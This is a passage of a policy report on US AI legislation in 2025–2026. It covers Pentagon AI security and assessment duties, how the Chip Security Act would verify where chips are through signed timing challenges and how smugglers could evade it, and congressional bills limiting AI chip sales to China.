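| 1 April 2026 | Set up the steering committee | 1535 | Nobody outside the Pentagon |
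| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team | 1533 | Defense committees, by briefing |
| 16 June 2026 | Put the AI security policy into effect | 1512 | Nobody outside the Pentagon |
| 16 June 2026 | Give an update on contractor standards | 1513 | Defense committees |
| 31 August 2026 | Report on the department's AI security | 1512 | Armed services committees |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose offices to lead on types of AI use | 1533 | Defense committees, by briefing |
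| 31 January 2027 | Report the steering committee's findings | 1535 | Defense committees and the public |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 | Defense committees, by briefing |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing major systems | 1533 | Defense committees, by briefing |

As of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for setting up the steering committee, no public material showed whether it existed or had met, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the lack of one isn't evidence that the deadline was missed. Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether the other 2026 deadlines were met. The steering committee's report is the only product in the table that the Pentagon must publish.

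Congress may not learn of a delay. Section 1533 requires each briefing within 30 days after the Pentagon completes a step, so if the Pentagon never completes the step, that clause never requires a briefing. Fixed dates for the briefings would have avoided this problem.

In March 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on plans for the steering committee. He suggested that the committee look at competition with China. The letter has no legal force, but Basumallik and colleagues argue that steady interest from even a few members of Congress could keep the committee from becoming a lower priority at the Pentagon.

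### A strategy built on speed

On 9 January 2026, three weeks after the act became law, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum with different priorities. It said that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI does not reliably do what its operators intend. Kraus writes that the strategy also includes an instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and a Barrier Removal Board to remove whatever slows AI down.

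A strategy can't repeal a statute, so the Pentagon must still give Congress the framework, the assessments and the reports. But the act leaves most of their content to the Secretary. Kraus thinks the assessment framework might be less focused on safety than its text suggests. That fear is reasonable, because an official who treats testing as a barrier could comply with Section 1533 by writing easy tests.

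Security rules have a better chance. Hegseth includes secure use in his account of "responsible AI", and Kraus sees cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon and Congress agree. Even so, Section 1513 requires the Secretary to weigh reducing security risks against slowing AI development. Basumallik and colleagues take the January memorandum as a preview of how he will do so. The memorandum's line about alignment does not settle how he will treat security, because protecting a model from theft is a different problem from making it obey. But strict security also takes time and money, and the strategy favors those who want to skip it.

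National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes for "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models". That period ended on 3 October 2026, almost eight months before the assessment framework is due. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether or how the Pentagon would coordinate the procurement updates with the framework.

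If the Pentagon decides how to buy models before it decides how to assess them, the assessment team will have to fit its tests into a process designed for speed or ask colleagues to reopen rules they have just finished. The team could avoid this by issuing interim guidelines early. Clear rules would also protect suppliers. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February 2026, and Basumallik and colleagues want standards that apply to every developer rather than reactions to one company.

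### Whether this is safety law

Kraus includes the assessment framework among the act's safety provisions, along with Section 6603's testing standards for the intelligence agencies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, makes stronger claims in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. It writes that Section 1513 "closes a dangerous gap" in the protection of military AI and describes Section 1533 as creating mandatory oversight.

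The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists the AGI policy under "Accelerates Safe, Mission-Driven AI Adoption", a fair description of a compromise that let members vote for both caution and speed.

Nearly all of these duties bind only the government. They don't require any AI company to test a model before release or to keep a dangerous model off the market. If an American chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen, Section 1533 would be relevant only if the Pentagon also used the model, and even then the law would not stop its public release.

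That objection is right about the gap but understates the military's own risks. Limits on a powerful user of AI are a form of safety law even if they do not apply to the developer. The Pentagon can connect AI to weapons and classified networks, so a failure there could kill people directly. Section 1061 of the act addresses part of that danger by requiring the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days when it waives its policy on autonomous weapons, and to explain why.

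Section 1513 will bind companies as well as the government once the Pentagon writes the rules. It could compel a frontier developer to protect its model weights, which Congress has not otherwise done. But the duty would apply only to developers with Pentagon contracts, and the Pentagon, which would enforce it, also wants the newest models quickly.

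## How would the Chip Security Act verify where AI chips are?

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to detect diversion of their AI chips, meaning the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export license does not allow. The Commerce Department would choose the method, and could accept electronic location checks, visits by inspectors, or formal statements from the companies that run the chips. US export controls bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, but a chip that leaves the United States legally may change hands several times abroad. A government that gets enough chips can train its own frontier model even if it fails to steal one.

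### The smuggling cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, mentions charges that same week against three people over billions of dollars' worth of chips, apparently in the same case. In what also seems to be this case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to peel off and reattach labels, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act*. This was presumably meant to satisfy anyone who came to count the machines.

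On 25 March the Justice Department announced another case. It accused three people, one Chinese and two American, of conspiring to smuggle $170 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips into China, 600 in all. That is about $283,000 a chip, closer to the price of a whole server, so the 600 may be servers or one of the figures may be wrong. The previous autumn, prosecutors had indicted three Chinese nationals for moving chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

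These are accusations, and they cover only what investigators found. Press estimates of the whole trade are larger. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), an advocacy group's appeal for votes, cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips entered China illegally in three months of 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that China's DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips.

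The act would not have covered one of the group's examples, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC came under investigation after its chips turned up inside a Huawei processor. Huizenga's drafts exempt companies that only manufacture chips designed by others, so TSMC would not have had to track those chips.

### What the bill would require

Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 3447 on 15 May 2025 with Democrat Bill Foster and six other members, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Republican Tom Cotton leads the Senate version, S. 1705.

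The bill covers chips in the Commerce Department's export-control categories 3A090 and 3A001.z, and computers in categories 4A090 and 4A003.z. In practice, these are high-performance AI chips, such as Nvidia's data-center products, and the machines that contain them.

Exporters would have two main duties. Before a covered product goes abroad or moves between foreign owners, it must have a mechanism that verifies its location. Anyone with an export license must also promptly tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about credible information that:

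- the product is somewhere other than the location on the license application
- a different user has it
- someone has tampered with it or tried to fake its location

The location check would force sellers to look for credible information. Without that check, the second duty would be weak, because a seller that never looked would never find any.

The Commerce Department could also verify a chip's location and ownership itself, keep a register of chips and their users, and require license holders to supply the information for that register.

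Huizenga revised the text within two months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed full replacement dated 15 July, made these changes:

| | As introduced, May 2025 | Draft of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for both duties | 180 days after enactment | One year |
| How to protect a chip | "Outfit" it with a security mechanism | "Secure" it with one, and audits or company certifications may count |
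| Products covered | Everything in the listed categories | The Secretary may limit the rules to products marketed for AI data centers |
| Later measures | Additional mechanisms, after a study | Enhancements to the existing mechanisms, with incentives to adopt them |

The original 180-day deadline was very short, since the department would have had to choose a technique and write a rule in that time, and chipmakers would have had to build and test whatever it chose. Huizenga kept the one-year deadline when he drafted the bill as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, 2025). His bill was still waiting for a committee vote the following spring.

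The study of later measures could have the largest effect. As introduced, the bill would have required the department to examine ways to check what a chip is computing and ways to alter the functions of a smuggled chip. Under the July draft, nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a "kill switch", a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or location hardware. This is weaker than a ban because it does not address the Secretary's powers under other laws. The draft would still require the department to mandate, within two years of the study, any enhancement that the Secretary considers appropriate.

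Under the July draft, the department would also recommend looser export rules for chips with approved mechanisms and could process their licenses faster.

The text that the committee approved in March 2026 kept the flexible approach. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says the required mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. Violators would face civil or criminal penalties under existing export law. Under the Export Control Reform Act, a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $340 million for a $170 million shipment. The bills on testing models set flat daily fines instead.

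### How a time delay limits distance

An internet address is poor evidence of where a chip is, because its user can route traffic through another country. Timing is harder to fake. The July draft calls the method "ping-based location verification" through a trusted landmark server but leaves the details to the department. A sound version would work like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signature but cannot produce it.
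2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

The number must be random so that nobody can prepare a signed answer in advance. Nvidia's recent data-center chips already contain such keys, which let a customer confirm that a chip is genuine, so the method might not require new hardware.

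Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometers of distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 12 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 1,200 kilometers. The server can rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

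If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometers away. That range includes Shenzhen, Hong Kong and Shanghai as well as Singapore, so the result can't show which of these cities the chip is in.

The fiber figure can understate how far away a chip might be. Radio signals travel through air faster, at close to 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a careful rule would use that speed. Someone with a perfectly straight radio link could be up to 1,800 kilometers away and still answer in 12 milliseconds. Hainan, the large Chinese island nearest to Singapore, would still be out of range at almost 2,000 kilometers.

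Delay can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Congestion, an indirect cable route and the time the chip needs to sign all lengthen the round trip, and a smuggler can add a pause deliberately, but nobody can make the signal travel faster than light. A single fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. Because a slow reply is only weak evidence of where the chip is, the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

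The server also has to be close enough to the chip for the result to be useful. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to prove that a chip had stayed in Vietnam, which leaves the chip very little time to sign the reply. Verification is much easier in Singapore and most of Malaysia.

### How a smuggler could get around the check

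A simple relay wouldn't hide a chip's location. If a smuggler used an ordinary computer in Singapore to forward each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back, which takes at least 26 milliseconds through fiber.

A stolen key is much more serious. If the smuggler can extract the chip's secret key, the computer in Singapore can sign challenges by itself and reply in a few milliseconds while the chip works in Shenzhen. The test locates the key, so it locates the chip only while the two are together. If every chip has a different key, the smuggler must repeat the extraction for each one, which would be slow and might damage expensive hardware. A flaw that let someone extract keys through software would be far worse, because it could work on thousands of chips.

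Disconnecting the chip from the internet is much easier. The server can't estimate the distance to a chip that never replies, and many legitimate chips will also be offline because they are in storage, under repair or on a closed network. The rule for handling missing replies therefore matters as much as the timing. If the department ignored them, the check would catch only careless smugglers, but treating every one as smuggling would overwhelm its staff with false alarms. A sensible compromise would give the owner a short period to restore the connection or show the chip to an inspector.

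The check also misses customers who use a chip from abroad. A Chinese company could rent computing time on a server in Singapore, and every reply would still arrive on time because the chip hasn't moved. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises this objection, noting that a chip in Singapore might serve an American cloud company or a Chinese shell company training a model. The bill's register of end users might help, but only if someone finds out who is behind the shell company.

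### Inspections, certifications and Nvidia's software

A human inspector can ask who pays for the electricity and read the customer list, which a timing test cannot do. Inspections can also be efficient at a large site. If one chip in ten is missing, an inspector who checks 29 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

The inspector needs to check the chips themselves, because the dummy servers and moved labels in the alleged smuggling scheme would fool someone who only counted boxes. A signed reply from each chip would expose a dummy at once, so the two methods work better together. An inspection also proves only where the chips were on that day, and a smuggler can ship them the day after.

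BIS probably could not do many inspections itself. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those employees would write the rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. Exporters would probably have to hire outside auditors for most site visits.

Certification would cost much less. Under the July draft, an American-headquartered company could periodically certify that all its chips are accounted for, provided the Secretary finds that it keeps continuous and secure control of them. This suits a large cloud company that owns and runs its foreign data centers, since it already has to know where its equipment is. But certification relies on the company's honesty, and the defendant in the Super Micro case co-founded an American company. The continuous-control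 requirement would at least exclude a firm that hands over the servers it sells.

Inventory software falls between the two. A program on each machine reports which chips are present and whether they are running, so the owner notices quickly if a rack disappears. But someone who controls the computer can alter or remove ordinary software, so the reports are reliable only if the chip signs them.

By December 2025 Nvidia had built its own tracking software, which data-center owners could choose to install to monitor their chips' performance. It could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, which makes it harder to argue that chipmakers can't build such a system. The bill would make location verification mandatory, whereas Nvidia's software is optional. Smugglers will not install it, so it would help honest owners find stolen chips but do little about smuggling.

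### The objections

Much of the technology industry opposed the bill. A newsletter article republished by the Office of Sen. Banks (2026) in July 2026 reported "significant opposition" to it and to two other chip bills. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy detailed the technical case against the bill as introduced.

The center says that some location methods are easy to spoof, that response delay is often unreliable for finding a precise position, and that nobody has tested such a system at the necessary scale. The lack of precision is mostly not a problem, because BIS does not need a street address and a fast reply can show that a chip is outside China. The doubt about scale is more convincing, because a working system would need landmark servers in many countries, a secure list of keys, and staff to follow up on failures. The July draft partly addresses this by requiring only techniques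 that are "feasible and appropriate" and by accepting audits as an alternative.

Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no backdoors or kill switches, because attackers would find and use them. The center agrees, saying that chips for export are the same as those for American hospitals and military systems, so a flaw in the security mechanism could reveal where sensitive machines are or let an enemy disable them. It cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in it the next year.

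The comparison fits a kill switch much better than a location check, because a chip can sign a random number without accepting commands or revealing its data. The center also overstates the bill when it says that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, since the original bill only ordered a study of ways to alter smuggled chips. The revised drafts removed much of the remaining concern, but any new code can contain mistakes, and a database of the world's AI chips would be an attractive target for spies.

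**Slower chips.** The center expects extra components, power use and processing. Some designs would require these, but signing a challenge takes very little processing. If it took 10 milliseconds once an hour and interrupted all the chip's other work, the chip would lose about 0.0003 percent of its time.

Foreign customers may not want chips that an American agency can locate, and the center warns that they could turn to Chinese suppliers. This objection has the best evidence. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Governments friendlier to Washington could have similar worries.

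Supporters reply that buyers have no equally good alternative. FDD Action quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who says the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and the gap will grow to seventeen times by 2027. His figures support the reply for customers who need the fastest chips, but customers with modest needs might accept slower ones. Under the July draft, the department would assess foreign competition every year and could extend American export controls to foreign-made chips. If that failed, it could waive the act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

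The official cost estimate doesn't settle the dispute over the burden on industry, because it leaves out chipmakers' main expense, the security mechanisms. The Congressional Budget Office found that the bill's mandates on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in federal law. But it counted only what companies that need no export license would spend to supply information. It excluded the mechanisms because a condition for getting an export license does not legally count as a mandate.

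### The committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up H.R. 3447 on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government reported approval by voice vote, but Huizenga's office announced a 42–0 vote. The Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2026) confirms that the committee ordered the bill reported with amendments but gives no vote count.

The recorded vote was 42–0, according to two bill trackers, FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* and CongressDocket's *Various Measures* (2026), which list the bill as approved "by the Yeas and Nays", Congress's phrase for a vote with a count. Reports of a voice vote probably describe an earlier step in the same decision. Govly's *Markup on Various Measures* (2026) says the committee voted in favor of each measure and postponed the recorded votes.

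The committee voted to approve the bill. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report smuggling.

### Whether tracking chips reduces frontier risk

At the markup, supporters talked about China's army and the race to lead in AI. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said advanced chips drive battlefield events and shape decisions about using nuclear weapons. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wanted to deny adversaries computing power and protect American jobs. His committee also tied the bill to its report on DeepSeek, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. None of them mentioned the risk of a model escaping human control or helping a terrorist make a pathogen.

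Chip smuggling could add to those dangers by supplying enough chips to train a frontier model. Suppose that $1 billion buys 25,000 chips at $40,000 each, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they would perform 10^19 operations a second and take about 116 days to reach 10^26, the threshold for a frontier model in both S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act. If the Financial Times estimate is right, three months of smuggling in 2025 could have supplied enough chips to train a model that American lawmakers consider dangerous enough to regulate.

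By the same calculation, the 600 chips in the 25 March case would need about 13 years to reach the threshold. A location system would therefore reduce frontier risk mainly by stopping large, repeated diversions, and it could miss some small ones without much harm.

Even a perfect verification system would affect only who can train a powerful model. It would not make any model safer or limit American developers, who can buy as many chips as they can afford. Chips already in China would stay there. There is still a reasonable safety argument for restricting supply, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and cannot withdraw them later. But a Chinese developer short of Nvidia chips might rent computing abroad or use domestic chips, and the United States would have no way to track those.

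A more ambitious argument is that governments can't enforce any limit on training unless they know where the chips are. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes two related reports from January 2024. RAND, a research organization, proposed chips that would stop working at full capacity unless the user renewed a license, or that could connect only to an approved set of other chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed similar controls and would also have users report data on what their chips process. Such systems could in principle reveal or prevent an unauthorized training run, including one by an American company.

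The original Chip Security Act ordered only a study of ways to check a chip's workload. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), Huizenga's June text for the pending defense bill, drops that idea and exempts chips inside the United States. Without workload checks, a location system cannot distinguish a chip training a dangerous model from one predicting the weather.

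Some of the bill's backers care about frontier AI risks. FastDemocracy lists Jay Obernolte, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran as cosponsors, and all three later sponsored bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model. The Chip Security Act could help keep one adversary from building such a model, but it aims to reduce frontier risk only indirectly, if at all.

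## How far did Congress get in limiting AI chip sales to China?

The Trump administration changed its policy on who may buy AI chips several times in 2025 and 2026, and members of Congress responded with five bills. Two would limit sales of AI chips directly. Another would cover chips that foreign users rent over the internet, a fourth would restrict the machines that make chips, and a fifth would pay people who report smuggling. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

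| Bill | What it would do | Furthest step outside the fiscal 2027 defense bill |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip sellers serve American buyers before Chinese ones | Passed the Senate inside the fiscal 2026 NDAA on 9 October 2025, then removed |
| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Let the Commerce Department license rented computing | Passed the House 369–22 on 12 January 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | Ban sales of the best chips and let Congress review other licenses | Approved by a House committee 42–2 on 21 January 2026 |
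| MATCH Act (H.R. 8170) | Restrict chip-making equipment, including allies' products | Approved by a House committee 36–8 on 22 April 2026 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (S. 1473) | Reward people who report smuggling | Passed the Senate without objection on 20 May 2026 |

### Serving American customers first

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just under the American limits on sales to China. The administration announced a ban on H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed it a few months later (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). In September 2025, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren offered the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill.

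Under the text in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), companies would need a license to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, apart from three groups of countries on favorable trade terms. To sell to China or another country under a US arms embargo, a company would also have to take these steps:

1. It publishes a notice of the planned sale, with the price and quantity.
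2. It gives American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms.
3. It gives those buyers preference.
4. It certifies that no Americans are already waiting for that chip or a comparable one, that it doesn't expect the sale to create a backlog or take up production capacity that Americans need, and that it isn't offering foreigners a better deal.

Officials would have to deny any application that lacked the certification.

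The backlog test would probably matter more than the waiting period. According to the bill's findings, demand for these chips "far exceeds the supply". If so, a seller could rarely certify honestly that no American was waiting, and the act would work as a ban until the shortage ended. Sales could then resume regardless of how China was using the chips. The test also might not block sales of a chip like the H20, because Americans have little reason to wait for a product weakened for the Chinese market. The Commerce Department would have had to decide which other chips were "comparable".

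### The fight over the fiscal 2026 defense bill

Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, put the GAIN AI Act in his manager's amendment. By late September, White House AI adviser David Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to remove it. The administration feared that the act would undermine its plan to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with its recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025).

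The House passed its defense bill, 231 to 196, on 10 September. Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025) notes that the bill left out the GAIN AI Act. The Senate passed its version, which included the act, on 9 October, according to Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips*. Briefly's news summary, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, gives the vote as 77 to 20.

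The Senate voted on the GAIN AI Act as part of the whole defense bill. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the act was in a package of noncontroversial amendments, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported chip limits alone.

Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Microsoft buys many AI chips, so it stood to gain from a rule that put American customers first.

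Banks called the act "simply an American first amendment". He and Warren did not want American companies, start-ups and universities to wait many months for chips while Nvidia filled Chinese orders. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) interpreted the slogan as an appeal to the Trump administration, but the administration was not persuaded.

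Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the act would be "detrimental" to the United States. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued in more detail that the act could damage the global market for American chips. A foreign buyer that might lose its order to an American at the last moment has a reason to look for another supplier. A narrower House draft of 30 October, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), partly addressed this problem by requiring licenses only for buyers in countries of concern or owned by companies based there.

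Bloomberg Government reported that by 20 November, White House officials were asking members of Congress to reject the act. Huang met Trump and lawmakers on 3 December. That day, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had kept the act out of the final defense bill. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* loosely says the House "rejected" the act, but negotiators left it out of the compromise text.

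A year later, Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland wrote that Nvidia had led the lobbying with White House support. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists" to fight his bill. The $5 million figure is Banks's own. Huang, who had just said that the best chips should go to American companies, replied that he didn't know the bill's details.

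Nvidia and the White House wanted the same result, so their influence is hard to separate. The provision was also easy to remove, because only one chamber had passed it, as a small part of a huge bill.

### The H200 decision

The administration loosened its policy again the same month, announcing that it would let China buy AMD's MI325X and Nvidia's H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. In January 2026, a Commerce Department rule replaced the presumption of denial for these chips with case-by-case review.

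Under the main conditions Khawam describes, exporters must certify that their Chinese customers screen users to keep out the military, the Treasury collects a 25 percent tariff, and shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of its American sales. That cap would still allow almost 900,000 H200-equivalent chips into China, roughly double the expected output of Chinese factories in 2026, so China's new supply for the year could triple.

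Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions, saying Nvidia "must live with" them. But Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security doubted that anyone could verify the certifications, because a buyer can pass the chips on once they are in China.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Republican Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced H.R. 6875 on 18 December 2025 with six other Republicans. The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would cancel existing licenses to sell advanced AI chips to companies based in China or five other countries, or with owners there. It would also give Congress 30 days to review each new license. The version the committee approved in January 2026 keeps the review for some chips and bans sales of more powerful ones.

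The division depends mainly on a chip's total processing performance, which is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800.

A chip is covered if its processing-performance score is at least 4,800, or if it has a lower score but fits a lot of processing into a small area. Fast memory or fast connections to other chips can also qualify it. The H200 is covered, and the H20 might be too, because of its memory. Before approving a sale, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress the application and certify that the buyer will not help a foreign military.

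The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a companion bill that Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced on 30 April, sets the main threshold for restricted chips at 21,000. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed it. The House committee's version would require the department to deny every license to export a restricted chip to a country of concern.

The restricted group also includes less powerful chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, if they meet the processing tests for covered chips. This rule targets new products designed to fall just under a limit. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, describes one candidate, the Blackwell-based B30A, which Nvidia was developing for China.

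Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reported that the bill would ban Blackwell sales to China "for at least two years". The ban would have no fixed end date. The department could not change the thresholds for 24 months after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, and any later change would need approval from several agencies. The department would also have to deny licenses for covered chips until 14 days after it submitted the strategy, so an administration that wanted to sell H200s would have a reason to write it quickly.

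Congress would rarely be able to stop a sale during its 30-day review. It would have to enact a joint resolution, which the President could veto. His time to decide would count against the 30 days, leaving both chambers less than three weeks to pass the resolution and then override a veto. Khawam counts about 300 such resolutions against arms sales under a similar 1976 law, and none has blocked a sale.

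In practice, committee leaders influence arms sales by raising objections privately before the formal notice. That custom depends on cooperation, and Khawam doubts that it would develop for chip sales under an administration that opposes the bill's purpose. Still, a public notice would make it harder for the administration to approve a chip sale unnoticed.

The department must also certify that a sale will not reduce the American lead over the buyer's country in total computing power. A literal reading would block every sale to China, because each chip shipped there narrows the gap, and the drafters may not have intended a rule that strict. But the department itself would make the certification, so officials who favored a sale could interpret the requirement more loosely.

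The bill would also let American cloud companies that meet security and ownership standards send chips to their own data centers in most other countries without some of the licenses they now need.

### The January vote and the campaign against the bill

Sacks opposed the bill before the committee met, endorsing a social media post that said it would handicap the President. Around a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks within two days, and two posts contained the same typo. Khawam cites an investigation by the publication Model Republic that linked several of the accounts to a firm that had run undisclosed paid campaigns before, but did not identify who paid for this one. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions", but Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

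The committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026. Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick voted no, and Republican Darrell Issa voted present. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) quotes Issa's complaint that "Congress is not a good regulator". He wanted lawmakers to review a sale early in the licensing process to avoid holding up production.

Members of the large majority still disagreed about the H200. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, would have preferred to ban its sale but supported the bill because it would at least delay sales. Republicans were willing to constrain the President's policy but not to condemn it, and the committee rejected, along party lines, a Democratic amendment declaring that selling H200s to China endangers national security. The Blackwell ban was easier for Republicans to support because Trump had repeatedly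 backed keeping those chips from China.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may still rent time on one in another country. The Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Republican Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate such rentals under existing export law.

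The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, covers a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item over a network if the Secretary of Commerce finds that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department could then require a license and penalize violations. Because the Act covers negligent access, a cloud company that failed to check its customers could face a civil penalty. Criminal cases would require proof of more than negligence.

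During the House debate, cosponsor Michael Baumgartner said the bill covers users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But the definition lists no countries, so the department could also apply it to a user in a friendly country who posed a serious risk.

The bill allows rules on remote access but does not require any, so it would do little under an administration that chose not to issue them. Democrat Gabe Amo pointed out in the debate that President Biden had included limits on remote access in a wider chip rule, which Trump had rescinded without replacing it.

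The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. In late June 2026, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging support for the bill and its Senate companion (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

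Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' use of overseas data centers. The department evidently found some authority for the rule in existing law. The House bill would make that authority explicit, which would help the department defend the rule if a cloud company challenged it in court.

### Restricting the machines that make chips

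The MATCH Act, which Baumgartner also sponsored, addresses another way China could get around a sales ban: making its own advanced chips. If it can make enough of them, limits on American chips will matter much less. Chinese factories still depend on equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, so the bill tries to align those countries' export rules.

The base text that the committee used, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets this timetable:

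1. Within 90 days of enactment, officials identify "chokepoint" equipment, which no country of concern makes in large volume at a quality close to the market leader's. They also identify the factories in those countries that produce advanced chips.
2. Diplomats immediately ask allied supplier countries to adopt matching controls.
3. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department restricts all American-made chokepoint equipment. Officials tell Congress which allies have not adopted matching controls. The department may extend the deadline for this report once, by up to 60 days.
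4. The department extends American controls to equipment from the countries that have not acted. It could claim authority over any foreign machine containing American parts, however few.

The act would expire after five years. It would exempt existing factories in China owned by companies based elsewhere, so a Korean or Taiwanese firm could keep supplying its plant there.

The text also requires licenses to service equipment at China's advanced chip factories, including remote repairs and software updates. This requirement could affect output sooner than a limit on new sales, because a factory needs working machines every day.

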